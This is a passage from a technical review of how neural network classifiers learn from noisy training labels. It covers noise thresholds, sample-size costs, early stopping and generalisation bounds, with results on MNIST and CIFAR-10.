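| 0.6 | 40% | 59.2% | 82.5% |

By the last epoch, the network had lost much of what it had learned about the true classes, but it still did clearly better than a sampler. These runs used strong augmentation, which changes colours and shapes as well as position. With ε = 0.4, the final clean accuracy was 60.9 percent without augmentation, almost exactly that of a sampler, and 70.1 percent with only flips and crops. A network can therefore behave partly like a sampler, and augmentation makes it behave less like one.

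Augmentation may help by making individual pictures harder to recognise, which pushes the network to rely on what many pictures have in common. Chen and colleagues argue that it works by narrowing the gap between the training set and the noisy distribution, but this can't be the whole explanation. New examples from the noisy distribution would each have their own chance of a correct label, whereas every altered version of a mislabelled picture has the same wrong label.

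### Can a deep network fit the noise without copying it?

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reports that large, deep networks can fit all the random labels with little harm. The networks were trained to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, all correctly labelled, with 1,400 automobiles added and labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks got worse on new cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles. The larger, deeper ones did best after fitting every random label.

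This design makes it easy to avoid copying the noise, since even the nearest-neighbour rule would mostly compare a new cat with correctly labelled cats and dogs. But Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found much the same when they gave the random labels to cats and dogs instead. Half of those labels were right by chance, so about 10 percent of the training labels were wrong. If the networks had become full samplers, this noise alone would have made them misclassify about 10 percent of new pictures, and their accuracy should have dropped noticeably late in training.

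The result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' WideResNet, which lost seven points between its best epoch and its last at ε = 0.2. The experiments differ in noise rate, number of classes and training schedule, any of which might matter. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that fitting every label can be the best choice for certain kernel methods, but left open how deep networks would do the same.

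Other theoretical results show partial copying. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) covers networks with binary weights that fit every noisy label. These networks do much better than guessing but don't reach the lowest possible error, and their error depends on the kind of label noise. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a three-layer network's clean error rose almost linearly with the noise level, as a sampler's would. The inputs had only ten dimensions, far fewer than a photograph has.

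### Networks that have fitted only part of the noise

The Feature Calibration conjecture doesn't cover the 2019 networks, because their training accuracies were only 24 to 58 percent. Nakkiran and Bansal proposed a looser version for such cases. It compares a network's predictions on training pictures with its predictions on new ones and ignores the training labels. If the network classifies 10 percent of the training dogs as cats, it should also classify about 10 percent of new dogs as cats.

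Nakkiran and Bansal tested this with a kernel method on MNIST, using different amounts of regularisation, and with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at successive points in training. In both cases, the confusion matrices for training and test images stayed close. When the network began to fit some of the noise in its training set, the same noise appeared in its predictions on the test set. Nakkiran later wrote that he was hopeful that distributional generalisation holds well beyond networks that fit all their labels. But he and Bansal had not worked out which groupings the looser version should cover, so it is only an outline of a conjecture.

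It does have a testable consequence for the 2019 network at ε = 0.8, which matched 40 percent of its training labels. If the network had memorised a quarter of its examples and predicted the true class for the rest, it would have predicted the true class for 80 percent of its training pictures, and its clean accuracy should also have been about 80 percent. Chen and colleagues measured 19.7 percent. If it had instead memorised about a third of its examples and drawn its other predictions from T, it would have predicted the true class for only 20 percent of its training pictures, which agrees with the measurement. Sorting the network's training predictions by true class would show which explanation is right, but the 2019 paper doesn't report this.

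If the predictions really were scattered on both sets, the reason is still unclear. A network that hasn't memorised a picture's label might be expected to predict the true class, as networks do early in training. Augmentation may be part of the explanation. A shifted or flipped picture could be closer to another training picture of the same class than to its own original, and the network would then give it that other picture's label, which is usually wrong at ε = 0.8. This would produce both low training accuracy and sampler behaviour. But it would also mean that the network had memorised many labels without this showing in its accuracy on altered pictures, and Chen and colleagues' later runs suggest that augmentation weakens copying.

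The three regimes describe networks that fit nearly all the training labels and networks that fit about as many as a perfect classifier would. At ε = 0.8, a training accuracy of 40 percent lies between the two, and no theorem here determines whether such a network's clean accuracy is 20 percent or 80 percent.

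## How much noise can be tolerated, and what does it cost in data?

A network can predict the true class from mostly wrong labels if it combines enough of them. Under symmetric noise, this is possible in principle as long as the true class is the most common label. With ten classes, that allows up to 90 percent wrong labels. But the number of examples the network needs grows very quickly as the noise approaches that limit.

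### The threshold

For a given input, let pₖ be the probability that its true class is k, and qₖ the probability that its noisy label is k. The two are related by the same straight line as clean and noisy accuracy:

qₖ = λpₖ + ε/(c − 1).

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare two classes:

qᵢ − qⱼ = λ(pᵢ − pⱼ).

The signal strength λ = 1 − cε/(c − 1) is positive exactly when ε is below (c − 1)/c. Below this threshold, the noise shrinks the differences between class probabilities but keeps their order, so the most probable noisy label is still the most probable true class. At the threshold all labels are equally likely, and above it the order reverses. The threshold is 50 percent for two classes, 90 percent for ten and 99.9 percent for 1,000. It rises because the wrong labels are spread over more classes.

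Gábor Lugosi proved the two-class case in *Learning with an Unreliable Teacher* (1992), and Priebe and colleagues extended it to any number of classes. Their theorem covers any classifier that estimates the noisy probabilities consistently and predicts the class with the largest estimate. If the noise rate ε is below (c − 1)/c, the classifier's accuracy on clean labels approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the number of examples grows, even if ε is unknown. An earlier guarantee, for small networks stopped early in training, covered noise rates only up to 1/(4(c − 1)), or 2.8 percent for ten classes.

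The transition matrix T is invertible whenever λ isn't zero, although Priebe and colleagues write that it is invertible only below the threshold. Someone who knows that 95 percent of the labels are wrong can still find the true class by picking the least probable label. The threshold therefore limits methods that treat the labels as correct.

In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measured how sharply accuracy drops as noise increases. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for ten epochs with symmetric label noise. Averaged over five runs, its clean accuracy was 91.3 percent at a noise level of ε = 0.8, 84.9 percent at 0.85, 9.1 percent at 0.9 and 0.1 percent at 0.95.

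### What "consistent" means

The theorem requires L₁-consistency. With q̂ₖ for the network's estimate of qₖ, this means that the average over new inputs of

Σₖ |q̂ₖ − qₖ|

approaches zero as the training set grows. For a clear picture of a cat at ε = 0.8, the network would have to assign about 0.2 to "cat" and 0.089 to every other class. A network that assigns almost all its probability to "cat" makes the right prediction, but its estimates are off by a total of 1.6, out of a possible 2. Networks that have memorised their training labels often have this kind of confidence, and many of them are confident in the wrong class.

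Faragó and Lugosi proved consistency in 1993 for fully connected networks with fewer weights than training examples, and later proofs cover convolutional networks and networks with more weights than examples. The proof for the last kind requires suitable starting weights, step size and number of training steps. These theorems show that some ways of training a network are consistent, but not that ordinary training is. The predictions of the 2019 networks followed T, which suggests that ordinary training may not be consistent, although a result from 25,000 examples can't contradict a theorem about unlimited data.

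Priebe and colleagues did not enforce consistency in their experiments, but the accuracy of their convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell only slowly until the noise rate approached 0.9. They took this as a sign that a condition weaker than consistency might be enough. One kind of decision tree is already known to tolerate symmetric noise up to the threshold without being consistent for every distribution.

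However, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* cites an earlier proof that even mild symmetric noise can make a simple model, such as a linear one, no better than random guessing. Symmetric noise preserves the ranking of classes by probability for each input, but a model too simple to match that ranking everywhere must do badly on some inputs to do well on others. Noise can change which compromise gives the lowest training loss.

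### Why weak signal is expensive

The threshold theorem doesn't establish how many examples are enough. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out a sufficient number for a simple two-class case. The learner has N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and each label is wrong independently with probability ε, which must be below one half. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

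A rule that misclassifies a share d of inputs disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε = ε + d(1 − 2ε).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share ε of the labels. If τ is the largest acceptable clean error, any unacceptable rule disagrees with at least τ(1 − 2ε) more. The learner will pick an acceptable rule if the sample is large enough that no rule's measured disagreement is off by half this gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

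m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [τ²(1 − 2ε)²].

With two classes, 1 − 2ε is the signal strength λ, so the number of examples grows with 1/λ².

Angluin and Laird illustrate their setting with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers. The official will accept an error of 20 percent and wants to be 98 percent sure of achieving it. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules. If every luggage search gives the right answer, 55 travellers are enough, by a simpler argument. With the formula above, the official needs about 900 travellers if 10 percent of searches give the wrong answer, 14,400 at 40 percent and 57,600 at 45 percent.

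These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a tighter bound for classes of rules with VC dimension d. With a noise rate of ½ − Δ, about d/(τΔ²) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and significantly fewer would not be. Since Δ is λ/2, the number still grows as 1/λ², but it grows more slowly as τ shrinks than in Angluin and Laird's formula.

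The square arises for the same reason as in the majority vote of samplers, where random error shrank only with the square root of the number of votes. Noise reduces the true class's lead over the others in proportion to λ, and a lead half as large takes four times as many examples to detect. Similarly, an opinion poll needs about 25 times as many respondents to detect a lead of two points as to detect a lead of ten.

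All this assumes that the mistakes are random. Angluin and Laird contrast their result with a model in which an adversary controls a share of the examples. For a wide range of learning problems, no method can then guarantee an error of τ if the adversary's share is τ or more. An official who wants at most 20 percent error could tolerate 40 percent random mistakes, given enough travellers, but not a smuggler who controls 20 percent of the examples. The formula also gives only the number of examples needed, not the computing time. Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can be intractable, and training a network by gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it.

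### Checking the price on MNIST

Rolnick and colleagues measured how many correctly labelled digits a convolutional network needs to reach 90 percent clean accuracy when there are α randomly labelled digits for each correctly labelled one. This is a good test of the 1/λ² rule because λ = 1/(1 + α) in their design, so the total number of examples should grow with (1 + α)².

| Random labels per clean one (α) | Signal strength (λ) | Clean labels needed | Total examples |
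|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/11 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 1/51 | 10,000 | 510,000 |

The total grew by a factor of 23, close to the (51/11)² = 21.5 that the 1/λ² rule predicts. Growth in proportion to 1/λ would have given a factor of 4.6, and 1/λ³ would have given about 100. The close agreement is partly luck, because Rolnick and colleagues gave round numbers for only two noise levels. If the true requirement at α = 10 was between 1,800 and 2,200 clean labels, the factor lies between 21 and 26, which still fits the square far better than the alternatives.

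Part of the extra data consists of random labels, so the number of clean labels needed grows more slowly than the total. That number should be proportional to 1 + α, and Rolnick and colleagues found growth slightly faster than linear. At α = 100, the rule gives 18,000 to 20,000 clean labels, or about two million examples in all. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 clean labels, which helps explain why their network still exceeded 90 percent accuracy at that noise level.

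As a rule of thumb, m noisy labels are about as useful as λ²m clean ones. The 25,000 labels in Chen and colleagues' 2019 training set at ε = 0.8 would be equivalent to about 310 clean labels. If Rolnick and colleagues diluted the whole of CIFAR-10 at α = 10, their 550,000 labels would be equivalent to about 4,500, even though nearly the same share was wrong as in Chen and colleagues' set. These figures are rough because the rule describes methods that average over labels, and a network that memorises individual labels fails to use much of the information in them.

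### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu and colleagues generalised signal strength to noise that can differ from one input to the next. For an input x, a classifier that predicts class j instead of the best class loses p_max − pⱼ in clean accuracy and q_max − qⱼ in noisy accuracy. The relative signal strength is the smallest ratio between the two losses:

M(x) = minⱼ (q_max − qⱼ)/(p_max − pⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. Suppose a picture certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and its noisy label has probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The ratios for the two wrong classes are 0.3 and 0.5, so M = 0.3. If a wrong class has the highest noisy probability, M is zero. Under symmetric noise below the threshold, every ratio equals λ.

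A loss in noisy accuracy at an input therefore limits the loss in clean accuracy there to at most 1/M times as much. Let u be the share of inputs with M at or below some level κ. On these inputs, the worst that can happen is that every prediction is wrong. On the rest, the clean loss is at most 1/κ times the noisy loss. Zhu and colleagues use this to bound the clean error of a method that simply picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes and ignores the noise. Its expected error exceeds the Bayes error by at most about

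u + (1/κ)√(V/n),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of examples and V is the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes.

They also prove that, for any method, some problem with the same u and κ causes an excess error of at least about

(1 − 1/c)u + (1/κ)√(1/n).

The first term arises because the noisy labels of the u inputs may contain no information about the true class, in which case a learner can only guess. The second contains 1/κ, so keeping the error constant again takes 1/κ² times as many examples. Since the two bounds nearly match, Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal.

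That conclusion applies to the worst case, for a learner that knows nothing about how the noise works. The upper bound also requires V to be small compared with n, which excludes networks that can fit any labels. With V = 1,000, n = 50,000 and κ = 1/9, the full formula gives an error of about 57, although no error can exceed 1. The theory explains how the amount of data needed grows with noise, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a real network. Zhu and colleagues accept that a large network trained directly on noisy labels often overfits, and that more elaborate methods often do much better.

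Their remedy is to train most of the network without the noisy labels. They recorded this part's output for each picture as a list of features, then fitted a linear classifier from these features to the noisy labels, with no correction for noise. They also chose the classifier's settings by cross-validation on noisy labels. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

| Features | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 0.85 | ε = 0.9 |
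|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.4% | 39.4% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 90.2% | 87.3% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures without labels | 92.5% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 10.1% |
| DINOv2, a large network trained without labels | 99.3% | 99.1% | 95.5% | 76.9% | 10.1% |

At ε = 0.8, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features classified 95.5 percent of new pictures correctly, compared with about 20 percent for the 2019 networks. Some of this improvement comes from the many other pictures DINOv2 was trained on. But the ResNet-50 trained without labels was trained only on CIFAR-10 pictures, and its features still gave 89.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues had about twice as many labels as the 2019 networks, but their results still imply that the 2019 labels contained enough information for a good classifier, or nearly enough.

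Zhu and colleagues did not report training accuracies. If the DINOv2 classifier memorised nothing, the straight-line relation implies a training accuracy of 19.5 percent at ε = 0.8. The actual accuracy was probably somewhat higher, because even a linear classifier can fit a few individual labels when it has many features.

In another of their experiments, accuracy fell when the noisy labels could change the features. The experiment used the worst set of labels from CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people. About 40 percent of those labels are wrong. A linear classifier trained on features from a small DINOv2 reached 91.1 percent accuracy, but when the researchers then trained the whole network on the same labels, accuracy fell to 67.4 percent. With clean labels, the additional training raised accuracy from 96.1 to 98.2 percent, so the method itself wasn't at fault.

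### When some wrong labels are more common than others

With ten classes, symmetric noise is harmless in the limit of unlimited data even if 89 percent of labels are wrong, because the right label is still more common than any single wrong one. Other kinds of noise can do damage at much lower rates by making one wrong label as common as the right one.

Patrini and colleagues changed the labels of five MNIST digits to those of similar digits with probability 0.6 (2 to 7, 3 to 8, 7 to 1, 5 to 6 and 6 to 5) and left the other five alone. Only about 30 percent of all labels were wrong, but a network trained on them had a clean accuracy of 53.0 percent. When only 20 percent of the affected digits' labels were wrong, accuracy was 97.5 percent. The network still generalised at the higher noise level. Its accuracy was close to the roughly 51 percent that a classifier would get by always predicting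 each digit's most common noisy label, which is correct for the five unaffected digits and wrong for the others.

The labels still contained almost everything needed to recognise the digits. When Patrini and colleagues trained the same network with a correction that multiplies its class probabilities by T before comparing them with the noisy labels, clean accuracy rose to 97.3 percent. But the correction requires knowing T, and when they estimated T from the outputs of a network trained on the noisy labels, accuracy was only 64.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues' case for ignoring the noise doesn't apply to someone who knows T. Their relative signal strength is zero for about half of these digits, so their bounds allow an error of about one half.

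Rolnick and colleagues diluted MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, then made one wrong digit increasingly common among the noisy labels. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that digit was almost as common as the true one. Noise that favoured a random digit did only slightly more harm than noise that favoured a digit resembling the true one.

The 1/λ² rule may explain why accuracy stayed high for so long. At α = 20 under uniform noise, the rule implies that 90 percent accuracy requires about 3,800 clean labels. If the researchers used all 60,000, they had almost 16 times that many, so the true digit's lead could shrink to about a quarter of its original size before data became too scarce for 90 percent accuracy.

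Label noise changes the best prediction more easily when a picture is ambiguous. Suppose a blurry picture is a cat with probability 0.52 and a dog with probability 0.48. If 20 percent of cats are labelled "dog" and all dogs are labelled correctly, the probability that this picture is labelled "cat" falls to 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416. The best prediction of its label is now "dog", even though most cats are still labelled "cat".

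Lugosi worked out how much such reversals can cost. With two classes whose noise rates a and b are both below one half, ignoring the noise multiplies the Bayes error, in the limit of unlimited data, by at most

1 + 2|a − b|/(1 − 2 max(a, b)).

For a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the factor is 3. If the noise rates are equal, it is 1. If no pictures are ambiguous, the Bayes error is zero, so the factor has no effect. The factor describes the worst case, in which every picture is just ambiguous enough for the noise to reverse the order, although Priebe and colleagues present it as the exact limit.

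Zhu and colleagues prove that symmetric noise is the only kind that preserves the best prediction whatever the true probabilities are. The noise rate may vary from picture to picture, as long as the wrong labels for each picture are spread evenly. If no pictures are ambiguous, any noise that leaves the true class as the most common label for every picture also preserves the best prediction.

Noise that depends on the picture can violate even this weaker condition at a moderate overall noise rate. With artificial noise of this kind, Zhu and colleagues' classifier on DINOv2 features had a clean accuracy of 93.4 percent at a noise rate of 0.4 and 74.7 percent at 0.5. With symmetric noise, it had 99.1 percent at both rates. Human mistakes seem less harmful. In the worst label set of CIFAR-10N, 40 percent of the labels are wrong, but the researchers estimated that a wrong label is the most probable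 one for at most about 4 percent of pictures.

### Choosing a model without clean labels

Somebody with only noisy labels also has to decide which model to keep and when to stop training. Training accuracy can't settle either question, because it rises as a network memorises wrong labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) studies stopping when accuracy no longer improves on held-out examples with the same kind of noise.

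Under symmetric noise below the threshold, clean accuracy rises linearly with noisy accuracy, so a model can be chosen by its accuracy on noisy held-out data if the held-out set is large enough. Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise guarantees that this works for every set of models. Chen and colleagues' theorem on diagonally dominant noise concerns the best possible classifier, and the available models may all be far from it.

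Suppose every class has one similar class that supplies 42 percent of its labels, and the remaining 58 percent are right. A model that mistakenly predicts the similar class matches the noisy label 42 percent of the time, while any other mistake never matches. A model that is wrong on 30 percent of pictures, always choosing the similar class, has a noisy accuracy of 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 53.2 percent. A model that is wrong on 10 percent, always choosing an unrelated class, has a noisy accuracy of 0.9 × 0.58 = 52.2 percent. Noisy accuracy therefore ranks the worse model higher. Toner and Storkey found a large error of this kind when they used noisy accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree with 42 percent pairwise noise. The chosen tree's clean accuracy was 18 points below the best tree's.

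Neural networks did much better than the theory guarantees. On the same data, a network's noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same time. Toner and Storkey compared noisy and clean held-out labels for early stopping on ten noisy datasets, with six loss functions each. They stopped training after ten epochs without improvement and went back to the best epoch. In 93 percent of cases, noisy labels worked at least as well as clean ones, or the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This criterion is lenient because each range came from only three runs, but many of the differences were small. On MNIST with symmetric noise and cross-entropy, clean accuracy was 88.4 percent with noisy held-out labels, 88.3 percent with clean ones and 34.2 percent without early stopping.

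Early stopping didn't always help. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, all six loss functions gave better results when training ran to the end. Early stopping was also worse there when the held-out labels were clean, so noise in the held-out labels can't be the main reason. Stopping after ten epochs without improvement may have been too soon.

Under very heavy noise, the size of the held-out set becomes the main problem. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiment with α = 100, a perfect classifier matches 10.9 percent of the noisy labels and a uniform guesser matches 10 percent, a difference of only 0.9 percentage points.

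With 10,000 held-out pictures, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. The perfect classifier's expected lead is about twice that, so the guesser would score higher about one time in fifty. With about 21,000 pictures, the expected lead would be three standard deviations.

Small improvements are much harder to detect. If one classifier has a clean accuracy of 91 percent and another has 90, their expected noisy scores differ by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If they disagree on 5 percent of pictures, each matches the noisy label in only about one in ten of those cases, so most disagreements don't affect the comparison and the rest favour each classifier almost equally. For the better classifier to lead by three standard deviations, the test would need about nine million noisy labels, compared with about 4,500 clean ones. Rolnick and colleagues,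 who trained on almost entirely random labels, still recommended test sets checked by experts.

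## What does learning theory require of training accuracy?

In probably approximately correct learning, the version of classical learning theory that Chen and colleagues cited in 2019, a classifier generalises well if its predictions agree with the observed labels of nearly all new examples. When 80 percent of labels are wrong, even a classifier that always predicts the true label can't do this. Agnostic learning, a later version of the theory, only requires the learner to do about as well as the best classifier available to it, however poorly that classifier matches the labels.

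### A limit on the gap

Suppose that training can produce any one of N classifiers, and that someone listed them before seeing the data. For a single classifier, training accuracy is an average over m independent hits and misses, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from noisy test accuracy. With N classifiers there are N chances for something to go wrong, and allowing for all of them gives a uniform-convergence bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list satisfies

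|training accuracy − noisy test accuracy| ≤ Δ, where Δ = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2m)).

Because the bound holds for all N classifiers simultaneously, it holds for whichever one training selects. The VC bound that Chen and colleagues used in 2020 has a similar form, with the VC dimension roughly replacing ln N. Training accuracy doesn't appear in Δ, so the bound is as tight for a classifier with 20 percent training accuracy as for one with 100 percent.

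The agnostic guarantee follows from using the bound twice. Let the learner's training accuracy be within η of the highest that any of the N classifiers reaches. Its noisy test accuracy is at most Δ below its training accuracy. That is at most η below the training accuracy of the best classifier on the list, which in turn is at most Δ below that classifier's noisy test accuracy. Therefore

noisy test accuracy ≥ best noisy test accuracy on the list − 2Δ − η.

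So the theory does ask something of training accuracy, but only that it come close to the best that the list allows. Under symmetric noise, the straight-line relation then leads from noisy test accuracy to clean accuracy:

clean accuracy = [noisy test accuracy − (1 − λ)/c]/λ.

With a million classifiers, 25,000 training pictures in ten classes, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, Δ is 2.0 percentage points. A training accuracy of only 20 percent then implies that the chosen classifier has a noisy test accuracy of at least 18.0 percent and a clean accuracy of at least 82 percent.

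Conversely, any classifier on this list with a clean accuracy of 90 percent or more must have a training accuracy between 17 and 22 percent. For a short list, then, good generalisation requires a training accuracy close to 1 − ε. Here that value is low, so no good classifier on the list can have high training accuracy.

The shallow slope of the straight line still matters, because a learner whose training accuracy is one point below the best may lose nine points of clean accuracy.

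### Where the chain breaks

A ResNet-110 has about 1.7 million weights. If each is stored in 32 bits, the list contains 2 to the power of 54 million networks, and with 25,000 pictures Δ is about 27, or 2,700 percentage points. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing Δ to two points would take about 50 billion pictures.

A less crude count of the possible weight settings wouldn't help much. At ε = 0.8, Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron reached a training accuracy of 96 percent and a clean accuracy of 20 percent, which corresponds to a noisy test accuracy of about 11 percent. Any bound that covers every setting of that perceptron's weights must therefore allow a gap of about 85 points between training and noisy test accuracy, even for a setting that has memorised nothing.

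The classical bound for a ResNet-110 is trivial because of the network's capacity. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the classical bounds become trivial in the presence of noisy labels, but the noise rate doesn't appear in Δ, and the bound is just as trivial when every label is correct. Capacity matters more in practice when labels are noisy, because the network can use it to fit the wrong labels.

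At ε = 0.8, the 2019 network's training accuracy was 40 percent, at least 20 points above its noisy test accuracy, which can't exceed 20 percent at this noise rate. The measured clean accuracy puts the gap at about 29 points. If the noisy test accuracy had matched the training accuracy, the straight-line relation would give an impossible clean accuracy of 280 percent.

### Failure to fit as evidence

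A uniform bound charges a network for everything that networks of its kind could fit. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, charge it only for what it did fit. The name stands for "Randomly Assign, Train and Track". The researchers take n examples with real labels, add m examples with labels drawn at random from all c classes, and train on everything together. Afterwards they measure accuracy on the two parts separately. Rewritten in terms of accuracy, their bound is

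clean error ≤ training error on the real labels + (c × accuracy on the random labels − 1) + a sampling term.

The sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The bracket is zero if the network's accuracy on the random labels is at chance level. With ten classes, each percentage point of accuracy above chance on the random labels weakens the guarantee by ten percentage points, and there is no guarantee for a network that has memorised all of them.

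An example with two classes shows why this works. Suppose a network matches 98 percent of the real labels and 52 percent of the random ones. About half of the random labels are right by chance, and the network should match about 98 percent of those too. To average 52 percent, it can match only 6 percent of the wrong ones, so it gives the true class to 94 percent of the mislabelled pictures, even though it was trained on the wrong labels for them. It should do at least as well on new pictures, because it wasn't trained on wrong labels for those. The formula gives the same result, an error of at most 2 + 4 = 6 percent.

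The last step of this argument needs proof. Garg and colleagues prove it for a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, and for linear models trained by gradient descent on squared error, under a mild stability condition. For deep networks, they instead assume that, apart from sampling error, a network makes no more mistakes on the wrong labels it trained on than on new wrong labels. Ordinary training would violate this assumption only if training on a wrong label made the network less likely to predict that label, which seems improbable.

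In the experiments below, the random set was a fifth of the size of the real one.

| Dataset and network | Bound without the sampling term | Full bound | Measured clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% |

Garg and colleagues call their bound tight, but this applies only to the first column of percentages. The sampling term subtracts another 30.7 points at 90 percent confidence, which leaves the bound loose, though still far better than a uniform bound for the same networks. For two classes, they also prove that the penalty for fitting random labels never exceeds the Rademacher complexity, apart from sampling error. Rademacher complexity is a classical measure of how well the most flexible classifier of a given type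 can match random labels.

In this set-up, an ideal CIFAR-10 network would match all the real labels and a tenth of the random ones, for a combined training accuracy of 85 percent. Any accuracy above that comes from memorising random labels, so it is a sign of a worse network.

The method can't certify the 2019 networks, because nobody set aside a part of their training data with reliable labels. One could add random labels to a set that is already noisy, but the bound would then apply to accuracy on noisy test labels. At ε = 0.8, converting the bound to clean accuracy would multiply the 30.7 points by nine.

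Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, looked for a sign of memorisation that needs no reliable labels. They compared two copies of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, one trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels (95.4 percent clean accuracy) and the other on labels with 50 percent noise (58.4 percent). They then trained each network on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on clean labels took 99 steps to fit the wrong label, compared with two for the network trained on noisy labels.

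To measure this, they take a small batch of randomly labelled pictures at each epoch, train a copy of the network on it for one step, and record how far the loss on the batch falls. The average fall over all epochs so far is the network's susceptibility. Across many kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 percent noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that the network had memorised.

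Low susceptibility isn't enough by itself, because a network that can't learn anything would also have it. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore selected networks with low susceptibility and high training accuracy. These networks averaged 76.2 percent clean accuracy, compared with 77.9 percent for networks selected using the true labels. After they removed the most susceptible networks, those with higher training accuracy tended to have higher clean accuracy. The straight-line relation predicts this, since training accuracy rises with clean accuracy in networks that don't memorise. So training accuracy can be informative, as long as something else has ruled out memorisation.

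The theory behind susceptibility is narrower than the experiments. Forouzesh and colleagues show that, for a two-layer network trained with squared error, noisier original labels lead to a larger drop in loss on random labels after a given number of steps. This links ease of memorising to the noise in the earlier training data, but only indirectly to clean accuracy.

### Stopping before the network fits the wrong labels

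Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that gradient descent can find a network that is always right while leaving the wrong labels unfitted. Their inputs lie in K tight clusters, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class. The network has one hidden layer and a single output. Each class is a number between −1 and 1, any two classes are at least g apart, and the prediction is the class nearest to the output. In every cluster, up to a share ε of the labels may be wrong. The theorem is that if

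ε ≤ g/8,

the network is wide enough and the clusters are tight enough, then after a limited number of steps it almost certainly predicts the true class for every input in every cluster. This includes the mislabelled training examples, so training accuracy equals the share of correct labels.

The proof uses the network's Jacobian, a table with a row for each training example and a column for each weight. Each entry gives the change in that example's output per unit change in that weight. Examples in the same cluster have nearly identical rows, so the table has a rank of roughly K, and most changes to the weights move a cluster's outputs together. Gradient descent quickly removes errors that such changes can correct, including the distance between a cluster's outputs and its true label. It removes most of the label noise only slowly, because the noise differs between examples in the same cluster.

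Suppose a cluster has 100 inputs of class +1, and 20 of them are mislabelled −1. If all 100 outputs move together, the squared error is lowest when they equal the average label, 0.6. This is closer to +1 than to −1, so the prediction is right for all 100. To also fit the 20 wrong labels, the network has to distinguish those inputs from the 80 almost identical ones.

With two classes at −1 and +1, g is 2 and the theorem covers up to 25 percent wrong labels. With ten evenly spaced classes, g is 2/9 and the limit is 1/36, the 2.8 percent mentioned in the previous section. Much of this drop comes from putting ten classes on one line, where a few distant wrong labels can pull a cluster's average past the neighbouring class. Classifiers normally have a separate output for each class, so we can probably infer little about them from this limit. Li and colleagues redrew half of the labels in MNIST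 (ε = 0.45) and trained a four-layer network on the result. With early stopping, the network still assigned nearly all training pictures to their true class.

They also relate memorisation to how far the weights move. The early solution lies within a distance of the starting weights that grows roughly with √K. To fit two inputs that are r apart but have labels g apart, the weights must move a distance of at least the order of g/r. This distance grows without limit as r approaches zero, which is consistent with the fact that no network can fit two copies of the same picture with different labels.

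The low-rank assumption looks realistic for some photographs. In a Jacobian for 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 directions were more than a tenth as strong as the strongest.

This theory assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, but in practice they change a good deal as networks learn features. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) drops this assumption for a two-layer convolutional network with two classes. Each input consists of a patch that identifies the class and a patch of random noise, and the probability of a wrong label can be any constant below one half. In the first stage of training, the network learns the class patch and predicts the true class for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong, training accuracy at that point is 60 percent and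 the error on new inputs is low.

In the second stage, the network fits a constant fraction of the wrong labels, and its error on test inputs rises to at least half the noise rate, here 20 percent. This result depends on an unusual choice of test inputs, whose noise patches are altered copies of those in the training set. A memorised patch is therefore more likely to cause an error than it would be on completely new inputs.

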